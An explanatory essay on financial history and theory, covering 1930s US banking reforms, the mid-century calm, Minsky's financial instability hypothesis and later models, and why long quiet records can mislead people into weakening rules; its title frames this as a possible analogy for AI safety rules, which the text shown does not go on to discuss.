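# Deregulation after long stretches of financial stability, and whether AI safety rules could erode the same way

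## Banking crises, the rules against them, and the quiet decades after 1933

Financial regulation limits what banks and other financial firms may do with other people's money. Governments have written much of it after crises and have often loosened it after years without one, and new crises have sometimes followed. How regular this sequence is, and how much the loosening contributed to the crises, is still disputed. The question also matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have begun to write AI safety rules that may have to hold through long periods without a disaster. Banking has a longer record, which in the United States includes the collapse of the early 1930s, a burst of lawmaking between 1933 and 1935, and then about four decades with few bank failures.

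### How a bank works, and how it fails

A bank borrows from depositors, many of whom can take their money back at any time, and lends to households and firms, who repay over years. A small imaginary bank might look like this:

| What the bank owns | | What pays for it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 | Deposits | $92 |
| Loans | $90 | Capital | $8 |
| Total | $100 | Total | $100 |

Capital is the part of the funding that belongs to the bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. If borrowers default on $5 of the loans, the bank owns $95, still owes its depositors $92, and has $3 of capital left. A loss of more than $8 would have made it insolvent, meaning it owed more than it owned.

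Leverage is how much a firm owns or lends for each unit of its own capital. This bank's leverage starts at 100 divided by 8, or 12.5, and the $5 loss raises it to almost 32 even though the bank has made no new loans. Owners still have a reason to prefer less capital, because a $1 profit is a 12.5 percent return on $8 and a 25 percent return on $4. But if the bank had started with only $4 of capital, the same $5 loss would have made it insolvent.

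Even a bank with no bad loans can fail, because its depositors can withdraw money faster than its borrowers repay it. Suppose depositors withdraw $50 in one week. The bank pays out its $10 of cash and must quickly sell loans to raise the other $40. If buyers offer 80 cents on the dollar, it has to sell $50 of loans, and the $10 loss exceeds its $8 of capital. It is left with $40 of loans against $42 of deposits. The depositors who waited bear the loss, so a depositor who expects others to run has reason to run too, even if they believe the bank is sound.

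Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money, because a public fund promises to repay them whatever happens to the bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the American fund, notes in *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023) that insured deposits have been safe ever since its founding, through many bank failures. The insurance covers deposits only up to a limit, and runs by depositors with balances above that limit brought down Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023.

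Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Insured depositors have little reason to ask how their bank lends. The bank's owners keep the gains from a gamble, while the insurance fund pays for losses beyond their capital. For this reason, the FDIC considers capital requirements and supervision necessary alongside insurance. Loosening them while the insurance stays in place is therefore riskier than it would be if depositors watched their banks closely.

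Supervision is officials' continuing examination of individual firms, as distinct from the written rules. An examiner can notice, for example, that a bank meets the minimum capital required of every bank but has lent far too much to a single industry. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explains in *About Bank Supervision* that both rules and supervision are needed because no set of rules can anticipate every risk. The distinction matters for any history of deregulation because supervision can slacken without any change in the statutes.

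### The collapse and the laws that followed

American banks were failing in large numbers well before the Depression. An average of more than 600 a year closed between 1921 and 1929, ten times the rate of the previous decade. According to the FDIC's history of its own founding, this caused little concern because most were small rural banks that many people thought were badly run. That changed in late 1930, when a wave of failures led depositors across the country to try to withdraw their money as cash. To meet the demand, banks sold assets and cut lending, which pushed down asset prices, drained cash from their communities, and put more banks under strain.

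Banks suspended operations in large numbers: 1,350 in 1930, 2,293 in 1931, 1,453 in 1932 and about 4,000 in 1933, including some that later reopened. In a 2025 speech, *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr puts the total at about 9,000 of the nation's 23,000 banks. Depositors lost roughly $1.3 billion over the four years, about a fifth of what they had held in the banks that closed. By March 4, 1933, the day Franklin Roosevelt became president, every state had declared a "bank holiday", an official closing of the banks.

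Members of Congress had made 150 proposals for deposit insurance or guarantees since 1886, according to the FDIC's history of its first fifty years, but none was enacted until this crisis. Roosevelt and most large banks opposed the idea, and the president of the American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous". Senator Carter Glass, who sponsored the main reform bill, also resisted insurance until it was clear that voters wanted it. Within a year of the law's passage, the association had endorsed the temporary insurance plan.

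Most of the new rules for banks came in the Banking Act of 1933, also called the Glass-Steagall Act. It created the FDIC, which began insuring deposits on January 1, 1934. The limit was $2,500 per depositor at first and rose to $5,000 that July for most institutions. The Banking Act of 1935 set up a permanent insurance program. Savings and loans, which mostly made home loans, got a separate federal insurer in 1934, according to the Cato Institute's series on the New Deal.

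The 1933 Act also separated commercial banking, which takes deposits and makes loans, from investment banking, which helps companies and governments sell stocks and bonds. Section 20 forbade banks in the Federal Reserve System to affiliate with any firm "engaged principally" in issuing or underwriting securities. Section 21 stopped securities firms from taking deposits, and section 32 barred the two kinds of firm from sharing officers or directors without a permit. Maues explains in *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)* that the separation was meant to keep bank credit out of speculation and steer it towards industry, commerce and agriculture. It was uncontroversial in 1933, but Congress repealed the limits on affiliation in 1999. Barr points out that scholars still debate how risky the banks' securities business had been.

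The Act also banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at will, and let the Federal Reserve cap the rate on time deposits, which stay in the bank for a fixed term or until the customer gives notice. These limits were meant to stop banks from competing for deposits with high rates and then making risky loans to earn the money back. The first cap under what became known as Regulation Q was 3 percent, starting in November 1933. EBSCO's *Banking Act of 1933 Reorganizes the American Banking System* describes it as well above what most banks paid, so at first it cost the industry almost nothing. The 1935 Act gave the FDIC similar powers over insured banks outside the Federal Reserve System.

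Securities markets had no federal regulation before the crash of 1929, according to Goldman Sachs's *The Glass-Steagall Act Separates US Commercial and Investment Banking Activities*. Two more acts, in 1933 and 1934, required fuller disclosure to investors, and Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police the markets.

### How quiet the quiet period was

Bank failures fell sharply after 1933. The counts from 1934 onwards come from the FDIC's *Number and Deposits of BIF-Insured Banks Closed Because of Financial Difficulties* (BIF is the Bank Insurance Fund), and the earlier counts come from the agency's founding history.

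| Years | Bank failures | Average per year | Worst year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–1929 | 5,711 | 635 | 975 (1926) |
| 1930–1933 | about 9,100 | about 2,270 | about 4,000 (1933) |
| 1934–1942 | 393 | 44 | 77 (1937) |
| 1943–1974 | 121 | 4 | 9 (1969) |
| 1975–1981 | 72 | 10 | 16 (1976) |
| 1982–1992 | 1,429 | 130 | 206 (1989) |

The rows are not strictly comparable because those before 1934 cover all commercial banks, while the later ones leave out uninsured banks and savings and loans. Adjusting for this would not change the mid-century figures much. The insurance fund opened with 13,201 banks, and four failures a year among that many is about one bank in 3,300. Most of the failures were also small. According to the FDIC's *War and Recovery*, the fund's losses averaged $366,000 a year between 1942 and 1970, and the single failure of 1962 cost it nothing.

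Besides the new laws, the calm may also have come from the safe government bonds that banks accumulated during the war, steady postwar growth, and a generation of bankers frightened by the Depression. It ended gradually. The FDIC saw its first large bank failures during the recession of 1973 to 1975, and failures surged after 1981.

A low number of bank failures is a poor guide to how many will follow. FRED's *Failures of all Institutions for the United States and Other Areas*, which includes savings institutions, shows no failures in 2005 or 2006 and a total of 292 in 2009 and 2010.

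### What counts as deregulation

Deregulation here means any weakening of a rule's effect, whether by repeal, exemption, reinterpretation, lax enforcement or failure to update it. This is broader than the everyday sense, in which a government repeals a rule. It follows the idea of "regulatory weakening" in Barr's 2025 speech, which covers both deliberate loosening by legislators and regulators and the "failure of the regulatory framework to keep up with changing circumstances".

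There is a good case for the wide definition, since one limited to repeal would miss what happened in the 1920s. Barr argues that banks were allowed into real estate lending and parts of the securities business during that decade, while nobody adjusted capital requirements for the added risk. The capital rules stayed in force but protected less than before.

But such a wide definition of deregulation makes it hard to refute the claim that deregulation came before a crisis. Finance changes all the time, so after almost any crisis an investigator can find some rule that had fallen behind. Barr's account of the 1920s even counts the old restrictions on opening branches, which kept banks small and undiversified, among the failures of regulation. Those rules were too strict, or strict about the wrong thing, and a sensible reform would have loosened them. Barr acknowledges that repeal is sometimes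 appropriate and that crises usually have multiple causes. The wide definition is usable as long as the investigator specifies, for each case, which rule weakened, how it weakened, and whether that had anything to do with the losses.

### The claim as a chain

Barr explains the pattern partly by psychology and partly by politics. As memories of a crisis fade, a repeat seems less likely, and people start to see rules more as burdens than as protection. The industry lobbies throughout, and these changes in belief help it succeed more often when the last crisis seems far away. Barr argues that the weakened rules then allow a crisis that stronger ones would have prevented or softened.

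Each step is plausible, which can make the whole chain look more certain than it is. If, for illustration, each step held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 40% of the time. The quiet period includes examples of each step holding and of each step failing.

The calm did change some beliefs. In 1963 Wright Patman, chairman of the House Banking and Currency Committee, said at the dedication of the FDIC's new headquarters, "I think we should have more bank failures". He took the near-absence of failures as a sign that policy had gone too far towards safety. The FDIC's histories also describe a new generation of bankers in the 1960s who were less cautious than their predecessors and pursued growth. The agency's own officials stayed wary for longer. In 1934 they warned that the low failure rate would not last, and around 1950 they still worried about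 a wave of failures that many people expected in the coming decade.

Beliefs do not always change policy, at least not quickly. Patman held one of the most powerful positions in banking legislation, yet the law that the FDIC calls the most sweeping banking reform since 1933 came only in 1980. By then inflation and high interest rates were straining the industry, so calm alone can hardly explain the law. Before then, most bankers had been content with tight regulation because it also restrained their competitors, so they had little reason to lobby against it.

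When politicians do loosen a rule, the change may be modest or reversible. Banks pay the FDIC a premium on their deposits. By 1950, failures were rare, the insurance fund held more than $1 billion, and banks were complaining that the premium was too high. The FDIC resisted a permanent cut, and Congress compromised by keeping the official rate but crediting banks with 60 percent of the premium income left after expenses and losses. The effective rate fell from 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits to 3.7 cents and stayed near there for three decades. When losses mounted after 1980, they used up the credits, and the effective rate returned to 8.3 cents. Congress loosened this requirement during a calm period, much as the chain predicts, but the formula tied the discount to low losses.

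The step from weaker safeguards to a crisis is the hardest to establish. During the Second World War the FDIC lost so many examiners that it could not inspect all its banks every year, and it did not catch up until 1951. Bank capital also fell, from 13.2 percent of assets in 1934 to 5.9 percent in 1944. Yet no more than five insured banks failed in any year from 1943 to 1951. The likely reason is that banks had few losses for their capital to absorb, since cash and US government obligations made up 79 percent of their assets at the end of 1944. Barr, however, cites research on the Depression which found lower failure rates in states with stricter regulation, such as higher capital requirements. These rules matter most when banks hold assets that can lose value. To blame a crisis on a loosened rule, one has to show that the original rule would have limited the particular lending or borrowing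 that caused the losses.

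## Minsky's argument that stability makes finance fragile

A long period of stability can make a financial system more fragile even if the rules stay the same. Hyman Minsky (1919–1996), an American economist and a director of a St. Louis bank, spent much of his career explaining why. Few economists read him while he was alive. Interest in his work revived only after 2007, when the financial system began to unravel much as he had warned (Mihm, 2009, *Why capitalism fails*).

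Minsky held that borrowers and lenders take more risk after good years, and that the institutions restraining them weaken over the same period. The first claim complicates the case for blaming deregulation, because it implies that some crises would have followed a long calm even if the rules had not changed.

### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, Minsky (1992) classifies borrowers by comparing their income with the payments they owe. A hedge borrower can pay both interest and principal out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but not the principal, and has to "roll over" the debt by taking out a new loan to repay the old one. A Ponzi borrower cannot pay even the interest without selling assets or borrowing more. The name comes from Charles Ponzi, who defrauded investors by paying old ones with new ones' money, but Minsky's Ponzi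 borrowers need not be dishonest.

Suppose a firm earns 12 a year and must repay 5 percent of its debt annually. Its class depends on how much it has borrowed and at what interest rate:

| Debt | Interest + principal due at 5% | Class | Interest + principal due at 8% | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Hedge | 8 + 5 = 13 | Speculative |
| 160 | 8 + 8 = 16 | Speculative | 12.8 + 8 = 20.8 | Ponzi |
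| 300 | 15 + 15 = 30 | Ponzi | 24 + 15 = 39 | Ponzi |

When the rate rises from 5 to 8 percent, the first two firms each drop a class, although neither has borrowed more or lost a customer. The third was already a Ponzi borrower, but the interest it cannot pay grows from 3 a year to 12. A firm with a debt of 90 would have stayed in the hedge class, since its payments would be 11.7 a year even at the higher rate.

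Minsky describes the same shift across a whole economy. If many borrowers are speculative and the authorities raise interest rates to fight inflation, speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, and existing Ponzi borrowers quickly lose their net worth. Firms short of cash must then sell assets, and because many sell at once, prices are likely to collapse, much as they do when a bank has to sell its loans during a run.

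Banks themselves fit the speculative class, because they rely on depositors and other lenders to keep renewing their funding. (The 1992 paper calls them hedge units, but it does so in the middle of defining speculative finance, so this is almost certainly a slip.)

### Two theorems about prosperity

Minsky's first theorem is that an economy is stable under some financing regimes and unstable under others. Where hedge borrowers dominate, most firms can get through a bad year by using up their margin of safety. But if many borrowers are speculative or Ponzi, a bad year forces them to sell assets or cut spending, which makes the year worse for everyone else. His second theorem is that an economy moves from a stable regime to an unstable one "over periods of prolonged prosperity". In the 1992 paper, Minsky argues for both theorems in words, without a formal proof.

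The argument for the second theorem starts just after a slump, when lenders are cautious and demand wide margins. Borrowers who pass these tests nearly always repay, so lenders and borrowers conclude that the margins were wider than necessary and narrow them. Minsky (1986) wrote in *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* that "success breeds a disregard of the possibility of failure." Most of the new loans also get repaid, which seems to confirm that the change was safe.

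Competition also encourages bankers to take more risk, even when they see the danger. Mihm attributes the process largely to forgetting, but Whalen (2011), in *Rethinking Economics for a New Era of Financial Regulation*, quotes an argument by the economists Gary Dymski and Robert Pollin that does not depend on forgetting. They argue that even if every banker had read Minsky and knew a crisis was coming, none would know when. Until it came, an aggressive loan officer would report higher profits and be promoted ahead of a cautious one. Minsky calls bankers "merchants of debt" and sees inventing new kinds of loan and new ways of funding them as a normal part of how they earn profits.

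Firms depend on one another because one firm's spending is another's income. Minsky borrowed a simplified equation from the economist Michal Kalecki and others, in which total profits equal total investment plus the government's deficit. Suppose investment is 100, the deficit is 20, and firms owe their lenders 110. Firms together earn 120, so they can pay. If a loss of confidence cuts investment to 70 and the deficit stays at 20, profits fall to 90 and some firms must default, however sensible each loan looked when the bank made it. If the deficit instead widens to 50, profits stay at 120. This is why Minsky thought large governments had made a repeat of 1929–1933 less likely, though he added that such support could make an economy more prone to inflation.

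Minsky wrote mostly about business borrowing, but others have applied his classes of borrowing to households. Pressman (2018), in *Hyman Minsky and behavioral finance*, treats an ordinary 30-year mortgage as hedge finance. A mortgage with a low introductory rate is speculative, because the borrower plans to refinance before the rate jumps. A loan whose principal grows is Ponzi finance. According to Whalen, American homebuyers had usually put down 20 percent of the price, but 42 percent of first-time buyers in the 2000s put down nothing. These borrowers needed house prices to keep rising, but prices fell from 2006.

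### Why restraints on finance lose their grip

Economies collapse far less often than this argument alone would suggest. *Market Processes and Thwarting Systems* (Ferri and Minsky, 1991) attributes the difference to "thwarting systems", which are customs, institutions and government interventions that stop an economy's swings from growing. The paper describes them as ceilings and floors. For example, a central bank puts a floor under asset prices when it lends to firms no one else will lend to, because those firms then don't have to sell their assets.

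Thwarting systems work for a while and then weaken, partly because people learn how a restraint affects them and adjust. A bank that faces a limit on one kind of lending looks for another kind that the limit does not cover, and if enough banks find one, the rule no longer restrains total lending. Ferri and Minsky therefore argue that policymakers have to keep adjusting their interventions.

A restraint can also stop working without anyone evading it. Their example is the American wage bargain after the Second World War, under which pay rose each year by inflation plus the gain in productivity. The rule kept workers' spending power growing by about 3 percent a year, which helped steady demand for two decades. In 1968 and 1969 wages rose faster than the formula allowed. From then on the formula added to inflation, because each year's price rises increased the next year's pay.

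If firms believe that the government will not allow another depression, they are less likely to panic, so the belief is stabilizing at first. But it also makes heavy borrowing look safer. Pressman argues that the better central banks are at preventing crises, the more people think a crisis cannot happen, and the more they borrow.

Ferri and Minsky help to explain why firms press for looser rules. A bank restrained by a rule can see the profit it is giving up, and it assumes that without the rule it would earn that profit in an economy just as calm. But if every bank had the same freedom, the economy would be less calm and each bank would gain less than it expects. Because the cost of a working rule is easier to see than its benefit, there "always seems room for improvement". How voters and officials respond to a long calm is a separate question, but they see the same one-sided evidence.

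Minsky still supported regulation. In a passage quoted in *Minsky Moments and Minsky's Proposals for Regulation of an Unstable Financial System*, he grants that reforms may "alleviate and attenuate" the forces behind instability. Pressman reports that he strongly opposed financial deregulation but doubted that governments would resist the pressure for it in good times. According to Kregel (2018), in *Preventing the Last Crisis*, Minsky had long thought a second Great Depression unlikely, but changed his mind by the early 1990s because he believed that governments had weakened both the floor that their budgets put under incomes and the floor that the central bank put under asset prices.

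Kregel also describes how deregulation can result from banks' troubles rather than from complacency. Safety rules limit how much banks can lend and so how much they can earn. When less regulated competitors take their business, banks' profits shrink, and officials who worry about the banks' health may loosen the rules to restore profits. This explanation fits the American banking law of 1980 better than fading memory does, because banks were already under strain when the law passed.

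### Palley's longer cycle

In Minsky's account, borrowers can go from cautious to reckless within a single economic expansion, yet most expansions end in ordinary recessions rather than financial collapse. Palley (2009), in *A Theory of Minsky Super-Cycles and Financial Crises*, explains this with two simultaneous cycles. The basic cycle, from hedge to Ponzi finance, repeats every business cycle, or roughly every decade by his estimate. The "super-cycle" spans several basic cycles, during which the thwarting institutions gradually weaken. A full collapse becomes possible only when they are too weak to stop an ordinary downturn from spreading, perhaps once in a generation. Governments then respond to the collapse by rebuilding these institutions.

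Palley divides the weakening of the rules into three processes: capture, in which firms gain influence over their regulators; relapse, in which regulators forget old lessons and accept that times have changed; and escape, in which new products fall outside rules written before they existed. Escape can happen even if no official's views change, but capture and relapse make it worse, because a captured or complacent regulator is slow to bring new products under the rules.

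He lists new financial products, fading memory, and what he calls data hysteresis as forces that encourage risk-taking. Data hysteresis starts after a crisis, when new rules make finance safer and the following years produce data with few losses. Banks and regulators use those data to estimate risk, but the rules meanwhile weaken, so the estimates describe a system that no longer exists. If strict lending standards keep mortgage defaults at 1 percent a year for twenty years, a lender that then drops the standards and still plans for 1 percent is using accurate figures, but for loans made under the old standards.

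The weakening may also not show in the economy's performance before the collapse. In one of Palley's two versions, the economy's swings grow larger as the institutions decay, which would serve as a warning. In the other, the swings stay about the same size until the institutions fail to contain one. Before that, anyone judging the institutions by economic results could not tell whether they were strong or weak.

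Palley argues that attempts to evade a regulation are a sign that it works, because a rule that nobody tries to avoid is probably not restraining anything. He is responding to critics, who often argue that regulation is useless because firms will find ways around it. His remedy for evasion is to keep updating the rules.

His paper offers diagrams and examples but no statistical test, and it is imprecise about timing. It is best read as a list of ways rules might erode, each of which needs its own evidence.

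### Two formal versions

Economists have built mathematical models of Minsky's argument to test whether it is logically consistent. *A Reconsideration of Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis* (2015), by Sudipto Bhattacharya, Charles Goodhart, Dimitrios Tsomocos and Alexandros Vardoulakis, presents one such model. In it, people do not know how likely good outcomes are, but they learn rationally from experience, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

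Suppose, as an illustration, that a bad year comes either once in 50 years or once in 10, and that people start out thinking the two equally likely. They would put the chance of a bad year at 6 percent. Ten good years in a row are more likely in the safer world (82 percent) than in the riskier one (35 percent), so people who live through them become about 70 percent confident that they are in the safer world. Their estimate for the next year falls to 4.4 percent, and after twenty good years it falls to 3.2 percent.

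A bank might have to choose between two projects. The safer one earns 6 in a good year and loses 5 in a bad one, while the riskier one earns 7 or loses 24. At the start, the safer project has the higher expected return, 5.3 against 5.1. After ten good years, the riskier project has the higher expected return, 5.6 against 5.5, so the bank switches. Its lenders have seen the same ten years, so they are willing to lend it more on easier terms. If a bad year then comes, the bank loses 24 instead of 5. A bank with capital of 8 would survive a loss of 5 but not a loss of 24.

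In this kind of model, calm makes a bad year more damaging but no more likely, since the true odds never change. The extra risk may even be sensible for a single bank, if the world really is the safer one. The model's case for regulation is that a bank that takes more risk and defaults raises borrowing costs for others, and it has no reason to take that into account.

Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov reached a related result in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014), using a model that involves no learning. Their economy has specialists, such as banks, who manage assets well and borrow to buy them, and households, who manage them less well. Small random shocks change the value of the assets. When a shock reduces the specialists' own wealth, they sell some assets to households, who pay less. The lower price reduces the specialists' wealth further, and the cycle repeats.

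The strength of this loop can be worked out in a few steps. Let *σ* be the volatility that comes from the outside shocks and *s* the extra volatility that comes from price changes, so that total volatility is *σ* + *s*. Let *a* measure the feedback: how much additional price movement the specialists' gains and losses cause for each unit of total movement. Then *s* = *a*(*σ* + *s*), which rearranges to

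*σ* + *s* = *σ* / (1 − *a*).

If *a* is 0.5, outside shocks of 4 percent turn into total volatility of 8 percent. The feedback *a* is larger when specialists have borrowed more relative to their own wealth, and when prices respond more sharply to changes in that wealth. In good times specialists are rich enough that prices hardly depend on their wealth, so *a* is close to zero and markets look calm, but *a* rises steeply after a run of losses.

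Suppose the outside world becomes safer and *σ* halves to 2 percent. Specialists respond to the lower risk by borrowing more and keeping thinner buffers, which raises *a* in bad times. If *a* rises to 0.75, total volatility in a crisis is 8 percent again. Severe instability can thus persist in crises even when outside risk is very low, which Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the volatility paradox. They also find that derivatives and other tools for sharing risk can lead to more borrowing and more frequent crises.

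Palley had argued in 2009 that models of this family could not capture Minsky's argument, because rational people who saw instability coming would act at once to prevent it. The volatility paradox shows that they might not. The specialists in the model understand the whole economy but still borrow too much, because each ignores how their own sales affect the prices that others receive. Palley is still right that neither model describes the gradual decay of institutions that he and Minsky thought decisive, since both keep the basic structure of the economy fixed.

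### Does low volatility come before banking crises?

Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer tested the idea in *Learning from History* (2018) with data on 60 countries from 1800 to 2010, though the data for many countries start much later. They measured each country's volatility in each year by how much its monthly stock returns varied. They then split volatility into a slow-moving trend and departures from it, so "low volatility" means low by the country's own recent standards. Finally, they estimated whether volatility in the preceding years helped predict a crisis, after allowing for other economic and political conditions.

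Unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, although the overall level of volatility did not predict crises. The effect was largest when the calm had lasted five years, in which case a 1 percent fall in volatility below its trend went with a 1.01 percent increase in the probability of a banking crisis. Credit also tended to grow unusually fast after periods of low volatility, which is the link between calm and crisis that Minsky would have expected.

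This is the best direct evidence for Minsky's central claim, and it covers a far longer period than the American experience that shaped his thinking. But stock prices are an indirect measure of how safe bankers feel, and the results depend on how one draws the trend. The study also does not separate Minsky's mechanism from deregulation. If governments loosened bank rules during the same calm years, part of the growth in credit may have come from the looser rules rather than from more confident lenders. Separating the two effects requires a record of how the rules changed.

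### Objections to the theory

The most common complaint is that Minsky never says when a crisis will come. Stockhammer (2025), who is sympathetic to the theory, concedes in *Two types of Minsky cycles* that there is "no canonical Minsky model", so there is no agreed forecast that events could refute. Papadimitriou and Wray (1999), in *Minsky's Analysis of Financial Capitalism*, count no American financial crisis between the Second World War and 1966, and more frequent and severe ones after that. But only a handful of banks failed each year until the mid-1970s, so the length of the calm depends on what counts as a crisis. Wray later told Mihm that the crash of 2008 was less a Minsky moment than "a Minsky half-century". Because the process can take anywhere from twenty to sixty years, the theory is of little use for predicting a crisis in any particular decade.

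Dymski and Pollin's argument is a partial reply. If bankers could predict when the crisis would come, they would get out beforehand, so uncertainty about timing is part of what keeps the boom going. The theory also makes claims that investigators could show to be false without waiting for a crash, such as that debt rises relative to income during long expansions and that lenders accept smaller margins. The theory is harder to test once it includes thwarting systems, because investigators can then treat a lasting calm as proof that the institutions are strong and a crisis as proof that they had decayed. An investigator has to identify what weakened without using the crisis as proof, as with the wide definition of deregulation.

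Other critics point to crises that did not follow a period of calm, such as the American collapse of the early 1930s, which came after a decade of frequent bank failures. A defender of Minsky can answer that those failures mostly hit small rural banks, while big-city finance was booming. A defender can also answer that Minsky claimed only, in his second theorem, that prosperity tends to produce fragility, and that war, falling crop prices or a foreign default can produce it too. This second answer makes the theory consistent with such crises but narrows its scope, since calm is then only one of several routes to a crisis.

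A third group of critics thinks that crises mostly reflect bad news about the real economy. Ferri and Minsky trace this view to economists such as Milton Friedman and Robert Lucas, who saw business cycles as the response of a basically stable economy to outside shocks. Gary Gorton's *Banking Panics and Business Cycles* (1988) gives historical support for a version of this view. It found that American panics between the Civil War and the First World War tended to come when rising business failures pointed to a recession. In Gorton's account, depositors were reacting to information rather than recovering from euphoria. The volatility evidence could also fit this view. Good growth prospects could both steady the stock market and justify more lending, and a crisis would follow if the growth failed to arrive.

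The two explanations are compatible for many crises, because a shock can determine when a crisis begins while earlier borrowing determines how bad it gets. In the example of the firm that earns 12 a year, the outside shock is the rise in interest rates from 5 to 8 percent. After the rise, the firm can't pay its interest if it owes 160, but it can still make every payment due if it owes 90. More firms would have been in the second position if lenders had kept their old margins, or if a rule had required them to. The remaining disagreement is over how much of the borrowing was a mistake at the time. If lenders had good reason to expect growth and were unlucky, tighter rules would have prevented some losses but also some worthwhile investment. If their confidence came mainly from a run of quiet years, the rules would have cost much less than the lenders believed.

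## Why a quiet record persuades people that a rule is unnecessary

In Minsky's account, lenders conclude from quiet years that borrowers are safer than they had thought. Voters and officials can similarly conclude that banks would be just as safe without the rules that restrain them. This second conclusion is harder to justify, because the rules were in force during those years.

### What fifty quiet years can show

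Suppose one person believes that banking is dangerous and that a bank rule prevents most crises, while another believes that banking is safe with or without the rule.

| | View A | View B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly crisis risk without the rule | 4% | 0.2% |
| Yearly crisis risk with the rule | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of 50 quiet years with the rule | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of 50 quiet years without the rule | 13% | 90% |

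Fifty quiet years under the rule are equally likely whether the rule prevented crises or was unnecessary, so they should not change anyone's mind about whether it is needed.

But someone who forgets that the rule was in force will read the record as showing how banks behave when left alone. They will judge the record 90 percent likely under View B and 13 percent likely under the other view, a ratio of about 7 to 1, and become 87 percent sure of View B. An official can make the same mistake without literally forgetting the rule, by estimating the risk of a crisis from the past fifty years and then using that estimate to decide whether the rule is worth its cost.

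The mistake can reverse a decision. Suppose a crisis costs 30 percent of a year's output, and the rule costs 0.3 percent of output every year. Someone with even odds expects repeal to raise the yearly risk of a crisis from 0.2 to 2.1 percent, which adds an expected loss of 0.57 percent of output a year. That is more than the rule costs, so they keep it. The person who forgot expects the risk to rise only to about 0.7 percent, which adds an expected loss of 0.14 percent a year, so they repeal the rule.

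Palley's data hysteresis is a related error, in which the rules have already weakened but estimates of risk have not caught up. In this example the rule is still intact, and misreading the record persuades people to weaken it.

Fifty years without a crisis do count against one other possibility, that banking is dangerous and the rule is useless. If the chance of a crisis were 4 percent a year even with the rule, the chance of going fifty years without one would be only 13 percent. The record is therefore decent evidence that either the danger is small or the rule works, but we can't tell from it which is true.

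Records from places without the rule can help distinguish the two views. View A puts the yearly risk of a crisis there at 4 percent, and View B puts it at 0.2 percent. If five comparable countries without the rule each had ten quiet years, those fifty years would favor View B by 7 to 1. A single crisis in one of them would favor View A by 20 to 1. But the countries may not be comparable. A country may lack the rule because its banks are small or hold safe assets, in which case its calm would be weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

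Investigators can also look for near misses during the quiet years. If View A is right and the rule is a capital requirement, banks should sometimes have suffered losses that would have ruined them if they had held less capital. If near misses hardly ever occurred, View B becomes more likely.

Loosening the rule and watching what happens is a weaker test than it sounds. Even on View A, a country has a 66 percent chance of a quiet first decade without the rule, compared with 98 percent on View B. Such a decade therefore favors View B by only about 1.5 to 1, though many people would probably take it as proof.

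### Why American banking was quiet

The quiet period in American banking has at least three plausible explanations, and each has different implications for what happens when the rules go.

One explanation for the quiet is that the safety rules worked. Barr credits the reforms of the 1930s with stabilizing finance and beginning the long calm. The timing fits, since banks failed in large numbers before the reforms and far less often afterwards. Those earlier failures are evidence of what can happen without the rules, which the quiet years under them can't provide. But the Depression had already removed thousands of the weakest banks by 1934, and the survivors took on large holdings of government bonds during the war, so the rules were far from the only change.

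Limited competition is another possible explanation for the calm. Caps on deposit interest gave banks cheap funding, and restrictions on branching kept rivals out of their towns. A bank with steady, protected profits has less reason to gamble and more to lose if it fails. Under this explanation, rules still produced the stability, but they did so by limiting competition rather than by requiring capital or inspections, and depositors paid for it by earning less interest. The calm could also end without any repeal if savers moved their money elsewhere. In the 1970s, many moved it to money market funds, which pool savers' cash to buy short-term debt and were not subject to the caps.

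The third explanation is a benign economy, with steady growth and low interest rates. It best fits the 1940s, when hardly any banks failed even though examiners were scarce and bank capital was thin. It also fits the end of the calm, which came with inflation and high interest rates.

The end of the quiet period doesn't show which of the three possible causes had kept it quiet, because all three failed at about the same time. High interest rates made the caps on deposit rates painful for savers, who moved their money into money market funds. That shift put pressure on banks and on Congress to loosen the rules.

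Comparing states is more informative. In the Depression research that Barr cites, bank failure rates were lower in states with stricter bank rules. The slump hit every state, so a benign economy can't explain the difference. But the states also differed in other ways, such as their dependence on farming, so the rules may not explain all of it. The comparison also shows only that strict rules helped in a severe slump. They may have made little difference in 1955, when few banks had large losses. If so, the mid-century calm was a poor guide to the rules' value, because banks had not yet faced the conditions in which the rules would matter.

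### How the memory of a crash fades

Whether people forget the rule depends partly on how they weigh their own experience. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel tested whether living through bad markets makes people more cautious with their own money. They used repeated surveys of American households' finances up to 2007 and matched each household with the inflation-adjusted annual returns on stocks and on government bonds since its head was born. They then estimated from the data how much weight people put on recent years relative to distant ones.

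Old and young people differ in more than what they have lived through. Malmendier and Nagel therefore controlled for age, survey year, wealth and income, and relied on changes over time in the gap between old and young people's experience. In the 1960s older Americans had the worse history because they had lived through the Depression, but by the early 1980s the young did, having seen mainly the poor markets of the previous decade.

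*Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (Gorman, 2009) compares households that had lived through high stock returns (the 90th percentile) with households that had lived through low ones (the 10th). The first group was 10.6 percentage points more likely to own stocks, a sizable difference when only 28.5 percent of all households owned any. They also kept 5.7 percentage points more of their liquid assets in stocks. Bad years for bonds put people off bonds but not off stocks, which suggests that the effect isn't only due to people having become poorer.

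The effect also fades. By Malmendier and Nagel's estimates, the 2008 crash has a weight of 6.7 percent in the lifetime experience of someone who was 30 in 2009. That weight falls to 3.8 percent when the person is 40 and 1.7 percent when they are 60, and it is zero for people born after the crash.

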